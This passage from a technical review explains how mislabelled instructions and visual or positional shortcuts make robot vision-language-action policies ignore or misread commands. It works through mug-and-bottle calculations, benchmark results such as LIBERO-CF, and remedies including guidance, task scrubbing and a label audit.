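The term $P(a \mid o, z)$ describes how operators carry out task $z$ in this scene. Its weight, $P(z \mid o, l)$, is the probability that the demonstrator was doing $z$, given the scene and the label. The weight combines the habit and the pull of the instruction from the earlier equation, applied here to whole tasks. Wrong labels change how often the policy carries out each task but leave the movements intact, since every component of the mixture is a competent demonstration of some task.

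*Label-Noise Robust Diffusion Models* (Na, Kim and colleagues, 2024) shows that an image diffusion model trained on partly mislabelled images also learns, for each label, a mixture of the true classes. *Robustness of Conditional GANs to Noisy Labels* (2018) shows the same for an older type of image generator. A robot policy receives the scene as well as the instruction, so the weights in its mixture can differ between scenes even if annotators make mistakes at a constant rate.

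### A mug, a bottle and 30% of labels flipped

The numbers in this example are a calculation from the formula, not experimental results. A robot faces a mug and a bottle, and every recording shows it fetching one of them. Annotators write the wrong name with probability $\varepsilon$, whichever object it fetched and whatever the scene looks like. If the mug accounts for a share $m$ of the episodes in this scene, then

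$$P(\text{mug} \mid \text{“mug”}) = \frac{m(1-\varepsilon)}{m(1-\varepsilon) + (1-m)\,\varepsilon}$$

Holk and colleagues injected errors into their datasets at a rate of 30%. One of these datasets shows a real robot handling bottles and mugs. Suppose that 50 of 100 recordings show the mug and 50 the bottle, and that 30% of each group have the other object's label. The label "mug" then appears on 35 recordings of the mug and 15 of the bottle, so the ideal policy fetches the mug 70% of the time when told "mug".

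The loss of information is larger than that figure suggests. An error-free label would settle the choice between two equally likely objects, which is worth one bit. With 30% of labels flipped, the label carries

$$1 + 0.3\log_2 0.3 + 0.7\log_2 0.7 \approx 0.12 \text{ bits}$$

Wrong labels reduce how much a policy can lower its training penalty by using the instruction. A policy that ignores the instruction has an average penalty of 0.69 for this choice, in natural logarithms as before. A policy that uses the instruction could reduce the penalty to zero if the labels were correct, but only to 0.61 with these labels.

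Now suppose that only 10 of the 100 recordings show the mug. Seven of them keep the label "mug", while 27 recordings of the bottle are mislabeled "mug". When asked for the mug, the ideal policy fetches it only 21% of the time (7 out of 34), although 70% of the labels are still correct. When asked for the bottle, it fetches the bottle 95% of the time, so tests of the usual command would again miss the problem. If the error rate fell to 5%, the policy would fetch the mug 68% of the time when asked for it.

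The bottle becomes the likelier response to "mug" when $(1-m)\,\varepsilon > m(1-\varepsilon)$. The term $m\varepsilon$ appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

$$\varepsilon > m$$

If an object accounts for 10% of the episodes, its name will usually produce the other object once the error rate exceeds 10%. For an object that accounts for 2%, the threshold is only 2%. With perfect labels, the mug's rarity would not matter to a policy that fits perfectly, although it would still limit how much the words could add to the training score.

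In this example, the policy has correctly learned that "mug" was an unreliable label in the recordings. A user who says "mug" nearly always wants the mug, but the policy treats the user's word as if it were wrong as often as the annotators' labels, because nothing in the training data indicates that users are more reliable.

The robot also looks competent when it makes these errors. Once the arm is well on its way to the bottle, nearly all the recordings that resemble the current image end with the bottle, so the policy continues smoothly to the wrong object.

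### Sampling, choosing or averaging

These percentages assume that the policy draws its action at random from the mixture. In the balanced scene, a policy that always takes the most likely action fetches the mug every time the user says "mug", so errors of 30% don't affect its choice. In the scene with few mug episodes, it fetches the bottle every time, whichever object the user names.

A policy trained on squared error produces a single movement, the mean of the recorded ones, because the mean has the smallest average squared error. Suppose the two objects stand 40 cm apart and each recorded action gives a target position for the gripper. With weights of 70% for the mug and 30% for the other object, the policy aims at a point between them, 12 cm from the mug. The table compares how the three policies respond to "mug".

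| Mug's share of episodes | Labels flipped | Sampling policy fetches the mug | Likeliest action | Squared-error policy aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 70% | Mug | 12 cm from the mug |
| 10% | 5% | 68% | Mug | 13 cm from the mug |
| 10% | 10% | 50% | Tie | 20 cm from the mug |
| 10% | 30% | 21% | Bottle | 32 cm from the mug |

The fourth column assumes that operators reach for each object in only one way. If they approach the mug from three directions equally often, the 70% splits into about 23% for each direction. A single approach to the bottle, at 30%, is then the most likely action even in the balanced scene.

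Datres and colleagues tested the averaging problem on data in which several actions were valid. On four simulated navigation tasks with between two and sixteen routes, a policy trained on squared error took an average path and never succeeded. It also failed every time on a real surgical robot that could grasp a piece of tissue in two ways. Another policy settled on one of the two grasps during training and succeeded 85% of the time. Either grasp was acceptable in that task, but when wrong labels create the second option, settling on one helps only if it is the one the user asked for.

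The navigation test was severe because the policies planned the whole path from a single image. A policy that receives new images may move away from the midpoint, because as soon as the arm drifts towards one object, the view starts to resemble recordings of that object. The block-pushing policies of Lynch and colleagues did well despite training on squared error, so either few of their labels contradicted the movements or the frequent new images let the arm recover.

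Many current VLAs use flow matching, which in theory samples from the mixture but may not in practice. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sampled actions from flow policies at ambiguous moments, such as when a robot could go round either side of a T-shaped block. The actions formed a single cluster each time. Replacing a random sample with the average of 64 samples lowered success by only 2 to 4 percentage points on three tasks. The drop would probably have been larger if the samples had pointed in different directions.

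The training data may have given those policies few options to choose from. Datres and colleagues estimate that LIBERO's recordings contain an average of 1.01 to 1.03 distinct options at each state, and about the same for the T-shaped block. These averages cover entire recordings, so there could still be a real choice at the start. On the navigation tasks, where the options were clearly separate, a flow policy succeeded at least 99% of the time with two or four routes. With sixteen routes it succeeded 41% to 47% of the time, and many of its outputs fell between routes. A flow policy should therefore be able to represent a two-way choice, such as between a mug and a bottle, but neither paper tested options created by wrong labels.

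### Random and systematic errors

The calculation so far treats the two names as equally likely to be wrong, but real errors often replace one name with the other and rarely the reverse. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls errors symmetric when every wrong label is equally likely and asymmetric when some are more likely than others. With pair noise, every error for a given label replaces it with the same wrong label.

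The difference grows with the number of tasks. Suppose a scene has ten equally common tasks and 60% of the labels are wrong. If the errors are spread evenly, 40% of the demonstrations with a given label show the right task and about 7% show each of the others, so the most likely action is still correct. If all of a label's errors come from one other task, 60% of its demonstrations show that task and the most likely action is wrong.

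Annotators might also write "place" on every recording of picking something up, as well as on every recording of placing it. "Place" then works like a vague label, and the policy's action depends on the scene. The policy puts the bottle down if the gripper already holds it and picks it up if the gripper is empty. Ordinary tests might not reveal the fault. Because the word "pick" never appears in training, the formula cannot be used to predict how the policy will respond to it, and more recordings with the same fault would not help.

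The error rate alone is a poor guide to how much harm label errors will do. If annotators consistently swapped "pick" and "place", every label would be wrong but would carry as much information as a correct one. The policy would place when told to pick, and swapping the words back would fix it completely. If labels are instead flipped at random 50% of the time, half of them are still correct, but they carry no information about which action was shown.

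Label errors can also depend on the scene, a case the mug calculation excludes. If a dataset has recordings from 100 kitchens and the names of the mug and the bottle are swapped in five of them, 5% of the labels are wrong. A policy that can tell the kitchens apart will follow instructions perfectly in 95 and choose the wrong object in the other five. If the same share of labels were flipped at random instead, a policy that samples its actions would succeed 95% of the time in every balanced kitchen, which gives the same average. Always taking the most likely action would eliminate the errors from random flips but not those in the five swapped kitchens. Such clusters of errors are plausible in community data, where one careless description can cover a whole batch of recordings.

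Theory about classifiers makes a similar distinction between kinds of label error. *Mitigating Memorization of Noisy Labels via Regularization between Representations* (2021) shows that symmetric errors, and the kind of asymmetric errors it analyses, change the expected training score only by a fixed rescaling, so the best classifier stays the same. This generally doesn't hold when errors depend on the individual example. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) adds that existing remedies can have a substantial chance of failing on rare examples.

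*PAVE* (2026) reports that randomly flipping 20% of the labels a critic network had assigned to a robot's own attempts lowered the policy's success on LIBERO-Plus from 87.0% to 82.7%. The instructions stayed correct, so the result doesn't measure the effect of wrong instructions. The paper also warns that systematic errors in rare situations are a different risk and that the test doesn't guarantee robustness.

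Systematic errors can do less damage than random ones. Na and colleagues trained image generators on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and measured how accurately a classifier trained on the generated images recognised real ones. Accuracy was 77.7% with clean labels, 69.0% with a 40% chance of a flip to a similar class, and 47.2% with a 40% chance of a flip to a random class. Part of the gap may arise because not every class has a similar partner to flip to. Confusing similar classes also lowers this measure less than confusing a cat with a truck. But a robot's user often needs words to distinguish similar objects, such as a cup and a mug.

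Training can partly undo the mixing if researchers know how often each label replaces each other label. Na and colleagues fit a separate component for each true class so that the weighted mixture of components reproduces the mislabelled data, then generate from the component for the requested class. With 40% random errors, this raised accuracy from 47.2% to 62.3%. The method fails if the errors have erased the distinction between classes, as random flips at 50% do with two objects. Researchers could estimate the error rates for a short list of robot tasks, but not easily for thousands of freely written sentences.

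### Why classifiers tolerate more errors

Results about noisy labels often sound more reassuring than the mug example. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) prove in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that, with enough data, certain networks reach the best possible accuracy on $K$ classes if fewer than $(K-1)/K$ of the labels are wrong at random. The limit is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten.

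In that setting the noisy label is the output. *GANs for learning from very high class conditional noisy labels* (2020) gives the formula for two classes. If an image belongs to a class with true probability $\eta$, flipping labels at rate $\rho$ changes the apparent probability to

$$\tilde\eta = (1 - 2\rho)\,\eta + \rho$$

This stays above $1/2$ whenever $\eta > 1/2$ and $\rho < 1/2$. A classifier that picks the more likely class for each image therefore still picks the right one, however rare that class is in the rest of the dataset.

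In robot training, the noisy label is an input and the recorded action is the output. Predicting the action requires inferring the task from the label, which depends partly on how common each task is in the scene. The limit for the mug is therefore its 10% share of the episodes, not 50%. The two limits are equal only when all the tasks are equally common.

### Finite data, memorisation and pretraining

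With a finite dataset, a large network can fit its training data more closely than the mixture does. Every recording has its own shadows and object positions, and the network can use them to memorise that a particular recording labelled "mug" ends at the bottle. Its response to a new scene then depends on which recordings that scene resembles.

*Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (2025) argues that diffusion policies trained on few demonstrations work much like a lookup table, matching the current image to the closest training image and replaying its actions. Even when shown pictures of cats and dogs, a policy produced an action sequence from its training data. In the balanced example, a policy that looks up the closest recording labelled "mug" would land on a mislabelled one about 30% of the time. Averaged over many layouts, it would fetch the mug 70% of the time, as a sampling policy would,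 but in any one layout it would make the same choice on every attempt.

Memorisation of wrong labels often comes late in training. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) reports that image classifiers first predict the true class even for many mislabelled training images, and only later fit the wrong labels. *Reason to Rote* (2025) found the same order in language models trained on arithmetic with some wrong answers. By step 4,000 the models answered almost all the mislabelled problems correctly, and they later memorised the wrong answers. But in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), networks learned the wrong labels faster than the correct ones when every update used the whole dataset.

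Stopping training early can therefore keep a network from memorising individual errors, but it does not remove the mixture, because the 70:30 split is the general pattern in recordings labelled "mug". Early stopping might help in scenes where mug episodes are rare. From scenes where both objects are common, a network could learn the simple rule of going to the named object, then apply it to the other scenes before fitting their statistics. It would then follow instructions better than a network that fits the data perfectly. None of these classification and arithmetic experiments tests this on a robot.

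Pretraining also offers some protection. *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) cites earlier evidence that pretrained networks resist noisy labels better than networks trained from scratch. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes a study in which adjusting only a small part of a language model worked better than retraining all of it when 20% to 60% of the labels were noisy, apparently because it left less capacity for memorising. But wrong labels still hurt fine-tuned language models more than typing or grammatical mistakes do, according to work reviewed in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026).

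A few errors may help in some settings. *Slight Corruption in Pre-training Data Makes Better Diffusion Models* (2024) found that slightly corrupting the labels or captions improved the quality and diversity of generated images. The benefit may not carry over to robots, because more diversity is a drawback when a user has asked for a specific object, such as a mug.

A VLA already associates the word "mug" with pictures of mugs before it trains on robot data, but mislabelled recordings could weaken the effect of that association. For a rough calculation, suppose the association is worth 30 correctly labelled recordings, and the scene with few mug episodes supplies 34 recordings labelled "mug", of which 7 are correct. The policy would then fetch the mug 58% of the time (37 out of 64), compared with 21% without the association. With 100 times as many robot recordings and the same error rate,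 the figure falls back to 21%, so in this example collecting more data of the same quality makes the policy less likely to do what the user asks.

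## When the scene alone reveals the task

Wrong labels make a policy blend several tasks in response to one command, but a policy can also ignore its instructions when every label is right. Suppose a dataset has 100 recordings from one kitchen, and in every one the operator closes the same drawer and the label is "close the drawer". A picture of that kitchen is then enough to predict the movement, so a policy that closes the drawer whatever the user says fits the recordings perfectly.

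Researchers say a policy uses a visual shortcut when it chooses its task from features of the scene that accompanied that task in training, instead of from the instruction. If the policy learned the shortcut from correct labels, correcting labels cannot remove it.

### How much an instruction can lower the training loss

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, give an upper limit on what a policy gains by using the words. The limit depends on the conditional entropy $H(l \mid o)$, which is the average uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. In natural logarithms, it is 0 if the image settles the instruction and 0.69 if two instructions remain equally likely. The same notation applies to actions:

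$$H(a \mid o) - H(a \mid o, l) \;=\; H(l \mid o) - H(l \mid o, a) \;\le\; H(l \mid o)$$

$H(a \mid o)$ is the lowest average loss a policy can reach when it predicts the action $a$ from the images $o$ alone, and $H(a \mid o, l)$ is the lowest it can reach when it also has the instruction $l$. Their difference is the most that language can reduce the loss. This difference equals $H(l \mid o) - H(l \mid o, a)$, because, given the images, the instruction provides as much information about the action as the action does about the instruction. Since $H(l \mid o, a)$ cannot be negative, the reduction is at most $H(l \mid o)$.

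For the counter with the cup and the mug, the limit is 0.69 if people ask for each equally often, 0.20 if they ask for the mug 19 times out of 20, and zero if they always ask for the mug.

Xu and colleagues assume that $H(l \mid o)$, the entropy of the instruction given the image, is small in most robot datasets. A recording contains many images but only one instruction, and two recordings with different instructions rarely share a nearly identical image. In their example, a visible drawer makes it likely that the instruction is about opening or closing it.

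The uncertainty about the task that remains after seeing the image can be small on average even when the instruction is essential at a few moments. All ten LIBERO-Goal tasks start from the same image, so the uncertainty at the start is $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. Once the arm is well on its way to the stove, the image reveals the task. If the arm takes a tenth of the recording to get that far, the average over all images is only 0.23, yet a policy without the instruction would still choose the wrong task nine times out of ten.

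The limit shows that a policy that ignores language would have a loss almost as low as the best possible one. It does not prove that training will produce such a policy. Xu and colleagues argue that it will because such a policy is simpler, but this is a claim about how networks learn and needs experiments to support it.

### Why an accurate hindsight label can add nothing

Suppose 20 of the 100 recordings of the drawer closing were labeled "open the drawer", and an annotator corrects them all. The correction is worthwhile because the policy is no longer trained on "open" paired with closing. But the operator closed the drawer in every recording, so neither the old labels nor the new ones help predict the movement, and the policy still has no example of opening that drawer.

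The saving remains zero even if the wording varies more. If annotators choose at random among ten accurate paraphrases, $H(l \mid o)$ rises from 0 to 2.3, but $H(l \mid o, a)$ is also 2.3 because the movement does not reveal which paraphrase they chose.

A hindsight label adds information when it distinguishes between behaviours in the same scene, as DIAL's labels did when they specified the left or the right can. In the kitchen, the annotator would need some recordings in which somebody opens the drawer and others in which they do something else nearby.

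The labels may still help in other ways. A policy that sees "open" paired with opening in other kitchens could apply the word in this one, depending on how strongly it associates the familiar scene with closing the drawer.

### Training a policy without instructions

Lian and colleagues measured how well a policy performs using images alone. Besides the LIBERO experiment described earlier, they trained a VLA on simulated recordings of a humanoid robot handling objects on a table, with the instruction hidden throughout. On 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark, it succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for a policy that received the instructions. The test scenes and tasks closely resembled those in training, so the policy could do nearly as well using the link it had learned between scenes and movements.

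Lian and colleagues repeated the comparison on two large collections of real recordings, BridgeData V2 and Fractal. The loss was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. They call these values comparable, although the first is about 60% higher. When they tested the policy without instructions in SimplerEnv, a set of simulated scenes that look different from the recordings, it almost never succeeded. Their ordinary policy, trained on the same collections with instructions, reached a success rate of 55.2%.

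That contrast complicates their conclusion that standard VLAs become vision-only policies. If the ordinary policy had learned only the shortcut, it should have failed in SimplerEnv too. The experiments show that the scene is often enough to identify the task, but a policy given both the scene and the instruction may still use the instruction. Testing this requires changing the instruction given to the ordinary policy.

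### Asking for something else in a familiar scene

Fang and colleagues, who described the policy's choice as a case of Bayes' rule, ran this test on three VLAs already trained on LIBERO, first by deleting the instruction at test time. All three completed between 94% and 97% of the tasks with instructions. Without them, OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA with a revised training recipe, completed 69.1%, π0.5 51.7% and π0 18.5%. Because these policies had never trained with an empty instruction, some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar input rather than a dependence on language.

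They then built a counterfactual benchmark, LIBERO-CF, with 50 tasks in four suites. Each task keeps a LIBERO layout but gives the robot a different instruction that it could carry out there. The new targets include other objects in the scene, former background items, and objects that the policies had not seen during LIBERO training. The researchers recorded how often the robot made contact with the requested object, which they call grounding, how often it completed the request, and how often it did the scene's original task instead.

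| Policy | Touched the requested object | Completed the request | Touched the original task's object | Completed the original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 63.0% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 65.6% | 60.9% |

The last column is the most informative, because the difficulty of the new requests alone would not explain why a policy carried out the old task. OpenVLA-OFT carried out the old task in nearly four out of five episodes.

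Fang and colleagues measured how much the old target attracted the arm by removing it from the scenes in one suite and keeping the same counterfactual instructions. The average share of episodes in which the gripper touched the requested object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%, and the share of requests completed rose from 20% to 40%. The removal also left one fewer wrong object to touch, so these gains may slightly overstate the attraction. With the old target gone, OpenVLA-OFT still touched the requested object in only 31.9% of episodes.

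### Amplifying the effect of the words

The same researchers propose a remedy called counterfactual action guidance, which leaves the trained policy unchanged. At each decision, it computes one movement from the image and the instruction, $a_{\text{cond}}$, and another from the image alone, $a_{\text{uncond}}$. It then exaggerates the difference between them:

$$a = a_{\text{uncond}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{cond}} - a_{\text{uncond}})$$

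Suppose the gripper would move 10 cm to the left based on the scene alone, but 6 cm to the left once the instruction is included. The instruction shifts the movement 4 cm to the right, and $\omega$ multiplies this shift. With $\omega = 1.5$, the setting for π0 and π0.5, the gripper moves 4 cm to the left. With $\omega = 3$, the setting for OpenVLA-OFT, it moves 2 cm to the right.

The movement predicted without an instruction can come from the same policy with its instruction deleted, or from a separate policy trained only on images and actions. The separate policy worked better. Using it, π0.5 touched the requested object in 46.3% of episodes instead of 30.8%, and completed 21.7% of requests instead of 13.2%. OpenVLA-OFT still completed only 2.1%, because its movements barely depend on the instruction and so there is little difference between the two predictions to amplify.

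Fang and colleagues also tried deleting instructions at random during training, a common way to prepare image generators for this kind of guidance. In the suite that targets background objects, the share of episodes in which π0.5 touched the requested object fell from 39.3% to 9.5%. Training on episodes without an instruction gave the policy more practice at choosing a task from the scene.

LangForce, the method that Lian and colleagues developed, changes the training objective instead. It adds a reward based on the ratio

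$$\log \frac{\pi(a \mid o, l)}{p(a \mid o)} = \log p(l \mid o, a) - \log p(l \mid o)$$

The right-hand side is positive when the instruction is easier to guess from the image and the action together than from the image alone. To estimate it, LangForce adds 64 trainable tokens to the network, which carry information to the part that produces movements. These tokens can draw only on the image when they come before the instruction in the input, but on both the image and the instruction when they come after it. The reward encourages the network to use these tokens to keep information that helps predict the instruction.

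In SimplerEnv, this raised success from 55.2% to 66.5% over an ordinary policy with the same base architecture. LangForce can strengthen a policy's use of differences already in the data, but it cannot supply information that the recordings lack. In the kitchen where the operator always closes the drawer, the ideal policies with and without the instruction are identical, so the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero.

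### When the words recall a place

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Seeing Is Not Reaching* that a stronger response to the instruction can send the arm to where the requested object used to be. The remedies above depend on the assumption that such a response brings the arm closer to the object.

They tested six VLAs on five LIBERO-Object tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed. In one test, they kept a scene unchanged but gave the instruction for another object in it, which the policy had learned to fetch in a different scene. The arm could then go to the target of the scene's usual task, to the requested object, or to the spot where the requested object stood when the policy learned to fetch it.

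| Policy | Episodes | Place of the scene's usual task | Requested object's place in training | Requested object itself | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

The top three policies take the visual shortcut. The π policies respond strongly to the instruction, since a new request usually sends the arm to a new place, but they reached the requested object in only 2 of 600 episodes. Zhang and colleagues call this the instruction shortcut. These policies link an object's name to its location in training, so when asked for the butter, they send the arm to where the butter used to be and grasp whatever is there now.

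Ordinary imitation does little to make a policy look for the named object instead of memorizing its position. If the butter is in the same place in every recording whose instruction names it, both strategies produce the same movement. The argument about language and scenes applies here with the roles reversed. Once the policy has the instruction $l$, the object's position $p$ can add at most $H(p \mid l)$ of information about the action, which is zero if the instruction always comes with the same position.

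LIBERO-Object makes this memory especially easy to form. Each requested object stands at one of only two fixed positions in its training scene, so the policy can use the instruction just to choose between two familiar reaches. The result shows that a policy that never locates the object can still pass a test that only checks whether the movement changes with the words. Homes contain far more variety, and the result does not establish how often a policy trained on data from them would use the instruction shortcut.

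In another test, the researchers kept the usual instruction but swapped the positions of the requested object and another object. π0.5 went to the requested object's old position in 121 of 200 episodes, but it reached the moved object in 42. The other five policies closed the gripper at the old position in 796 of 800 episodes.

They traced this difference to two routes by which the instruction influences π0.5's movements. In the first, the instruction feeds into the parts of the network that represent the image, which the parts that produce the action then use. This lets the model locate the named object where it is now. In the second, the parts that produce the action use the instruction directly. The researchers blocked each route in turn and counted reaches more strictly, excluding cases where the swapped object had landed on another task's usual spot. Blocking the route through the image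 reduced reaches to the moved object from 29 of 200 to none, while blocking the direct route increased them to 64.

The policy can locate the object and use that location to guide the arm, but the direct route pulls the arm back to the remembered place. This conflict is hard to see in familiar scenes. With the objects in their original places, π0.5 still reached the target in 199 of 200 episodes after the researchers blocked the direct route.

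Zhang and colleagues used this finding to design a correction that strengthens the route through the image and suppresses the direct one, without retraining the model. On the ten LIBERO-Object tasks with swapped positions, it raised π0.5's success rate from 16.6% to 40.8%, while success on the original LIBERO tasks fell from 96.7% to 95.2%. They tuned the correction's strength on a few of the starting positions used in the evaluation, so the gain may be slightly overstated.

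Counterfactual action guidance did not help here, and success was 16.4%. It amplifies every effect of the instruction, including the pull towards the requested object's old position. When the request was for alphabet soup, guidance reduced correct reaches from 21 of 50 to 5, and most of the other reaches ended at the butter, which now stood where the soup had been.

LangForce may have a similar drawback. In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested it on LIBERO-PRO, which changes either the request or the positions of the objects. On the Spatial suite, LangForce completed 48% of the changed requests, compared with 1% for π0.5. When objects had moved on the Goal suite, it succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 38% for π0.5. Xu and colleagues suggest that forcing a closer link between words and actions suppressed the visual cues needed to adapt to a new layout. The size of LangForce's advantage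 on changed requests is uncertain, because Zhang and colleagues measured an average of 29.6% for π0.5 on such requests across three suites.

APT first uses images and actions to train the part of the network that produces movements, and introduces instructions afterwards. This ordering, which comes from the same factorisation as the limit on the loss, is meant to let the policy learn how to move before it can mistake a scene for a command. APT averaged 27% across LIBERO-PRO's eight tests, compared with 14% for LangForce and 11% for π0.5. In a separate simulation, it picked up unfamiliar objects with 84% success, compared with 56% for the same design without the separate first stage. But the instructions in that simulation's training data already named a random object from each table, so the second result is weak evidence of how APT would perform when trained on data in which the scene reveals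 the task.

### Adding other instructions and actions to the same scene

The most direct remedy is to record several tasks in each scene. Fang and colleagues tried this on a real Franka arm, with 20 demonstrations of each scene's usual task and up to two of each alternative. These are the results for π0.5 without guidance, over ten trials per instruction.

| Alternative request | No extra demonstrations | One | Two |
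|---|---|---|---|
| Take the left cup | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Take the right cup | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Put the cup on the plate | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Put the cup in the basket | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Two demonstrations were sometimes enough to compete with 20 demonstrations of the usual task, but success with the right cup remained low. Ten trials are too few to measure the differences precisely.

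*CAST* generates the alternatives automatically. The researchers worked mainly with recordings of robots driving through buildings and parks, and many of the recordings had no instructions. A vision-language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, first wrote hindsight instructions for the routes. A program then divided each route into simple movements, such as "turn left" and "go forward", based on how sharply the robot turned and how far it travelled.

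At the boundaries between these movements, the model proposed other things the robot could have done. If the robot had turned right into a hallway, for example, the model might suggest going to a door on the left and pair that instruction with the command "turn left". A smaller policy, trained only to carry out such simple commands, then produced the movement. This was added to the dataset as a new ending to the recording, so the same image appeared with several instructions and a different action for each.

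The researchers explain the benefit with a lower limit that complements the upper one. If $c$ is the simple command that matches an action, then

$$I(a; l \mid o) \;\ge\; H(c \mid o) - H(c \mid l, o)$$

The left-hand side is the saving from earlier, the information about the action that the instruction adds to what the image provides. If every image has one command, the right-hand side is zero. If an image has four equally common commands, and each full instruction implies exactly one of them, the right-hand side is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39. A policy that ignores the instruction then incurs a substantial penalty at that image.

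The main comparison was between a policy trained on the recorded routes with only hindsight instructions and one trained on the same routes plus the generated alternatives. Over 27 instructions in three real environments, the policy trained with alternatives succeeded 53% of the time, 27 percentage points more than the other. The policy trained only on hindsight labels could drive competently and avoid obstacles, but it tended to take generic routes, and the instructions had little effect on where it went. The researchers also report a 27% improvement for a robot arm picking up and placing objects among distractors.

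The generated data also gave the policy more examples and more varied sentences, so the experiment does not show that the whole gain came from having several actions per image. The vision-language model can suggest something impossible or pair an instruction with the wrong simple command, which would bring back the wrong labels that hindsight relabeling is meant to remove. Because the method creates no new images of what the robot would have seen after it left the recorded route, each new ending is a short movement, and the policy has to rely on its other training to continue.

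### Making the scene a less reliable clue

In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) use a method called task scrubbing to make the visual clue harder to use without changing the recordings. It is meant for clues that are irrelevant to carrying out the task, such as the camera angle. They trained policies on two LIBERO-Spatial tasks, each filmed from its own viewpoint, then swapped the viewpoints at test time. A policy that follows the words should still do the requested task, while one that relies on the viewpoint will attempt the other.

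Task scrubbing adds a small classifier that predicts the task from the policy's visual features. Training improves the classifier but also adjusts the visual features to make it fail. The features that reveal the task therefore keep changing, which makes them a less stable basis for choosing actions than the instruction.

The table shows each policy's results at the largest difference between viewpoints, averaged over three training runs. A shortcut means that the robot attempted the task that matched the viewpoint instead of the one in the instruction.

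| Policy | Success with swapped viewpoints | Shortcuts with swapped viewpoints | Success with familiar viewpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |
| MiniVLA | 0% → 26% | 100% → 0% | 50% → 44% |
| π0 | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5 | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

π0.5 is the exception, because the method worked in two runs and left a shortcut rate of about 90% in the third. Scrubbing also helped on a real two-armed robot that had to put a cup on the left or the right. When both the cup's colour and a towel in the background gave away the task in training, one version of SmolVLA always followed those clues in the swapped test. After scrubbing, it followed the instruction and succeeded in every trial, though the researchers trained only one policy for each condition.

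These policies learned from the same recordings, so the most that language could help was the same for all of them, yet SmolVLA took no shortcuts even before scrubbing. Replacing its pretrained vision-language model with another made it take them. The data therefore make a shortcut possible, but the network and its earlier training help determine whether the policy takes it. The kind of clue also matters, since SmolVLA usually followed the scene in Zhang and colleagues' test.

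Getting a network to attend to the words is also not enough to prevent the shortcut. Gerigk and colleagues directly penalised attention to the image, which raised their measure of language's influence above 90% in every policy tested, but π0 still took the shortcut in 68% of the swapped episodes.

Scrubbing needs a task label for each recording, which is simple for two tasks but harder for thousands of freely written hindsight instructions. Gerigk and colleagues tested only pairs of tasks. They also chose the strength of the method for each policy partly by its success in the swapped condition. A developer who did not know about the misleading clue would not have that information.

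Some visual clues to the task are useful. The camera angle should not influence what a robot does, but the state of the kitchen sometimes should. In CoachSI's long kitchen tasks, for example, only the scene shows which step remains. If a developer treated the steps as separate tasks and removed the features that distinguish them, the policy would lose information it needs to carry out the request.

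## Experiments that corrupt instructions and then repair them

A policy that can identify its task from the scene may score well even if many of its training labels are wrong. To measure the harm from wrong labels, researchers need to know which labels are wrong and test the policy in scenes where the task is unclear without the instruction. Holk and colleagues did both. They gave 30% of their robot recordings a wrong instruction, used an automatic audit to find the errors, and compared policies trained on the corrupted and repaired data.

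### How the audit finds a wrong label

The audit, called Multimodal Probabilistic Fusion (MMPF), relies on similarity between recordings of the same task. A recording's label is probably wrong if most similar recordings have a different label.

Each episode includes footage from a head camera and a wrist camera, and the robot's own readings. A pretrained video network, Cosmos-Embed, turns each camera's footage into a vector. Holk and colleagues knew of no comparable general-purpose network for robot readings, so they trained a small one on each dataset's readings and actions. It learned by filling in hidden parts of a recording and telling forward recordings from reversed ones. They did not give it the instructions, so wrong labels could not distort its vectors.

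For each source $m$, the audit finds the 30 episodes closest to episode $i$ and adds up their labels, giving closer neighbours more weight:

$$p_m^{\text{near}}(y \mid i) = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\,[\tilde{y}_j = y]}{\sum_j w_{ij}}$$

Here $\tilde{y}_j$ is the label attached to neighbour $j$, the bracket equals 1 if that label is $y$ and 0 otherwise, and the weight $w_{ij}$ shrinks exponentially with distance. The audit also averages the vectors of all episodes that share a label, and makes a second estimate from episode $i$'s distance to each average. It then multiplies the two estimates, takes the square root and rescales the results to sum to one. A label therefore needs support from both the neighbours and the averages.

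The last step combines the sources, giving more weight to those that point clearly to one task:

$$\log p(y \mid i) = \sum_m r_{i,m} \log p_m(y \mid i) + \text{constant}, \qquad r_{i,m} = 1 - \frac{H(p_m)}{\log C}$$

$H(p_m)$ is the entropy of the source's estimate and $C$ is the number of tasks. A blocked camera that makes all the tasks look equally likely has a weight of zero. If the most likely task differs from the attached label, the audit flags the episode and proposes that task as the correction.

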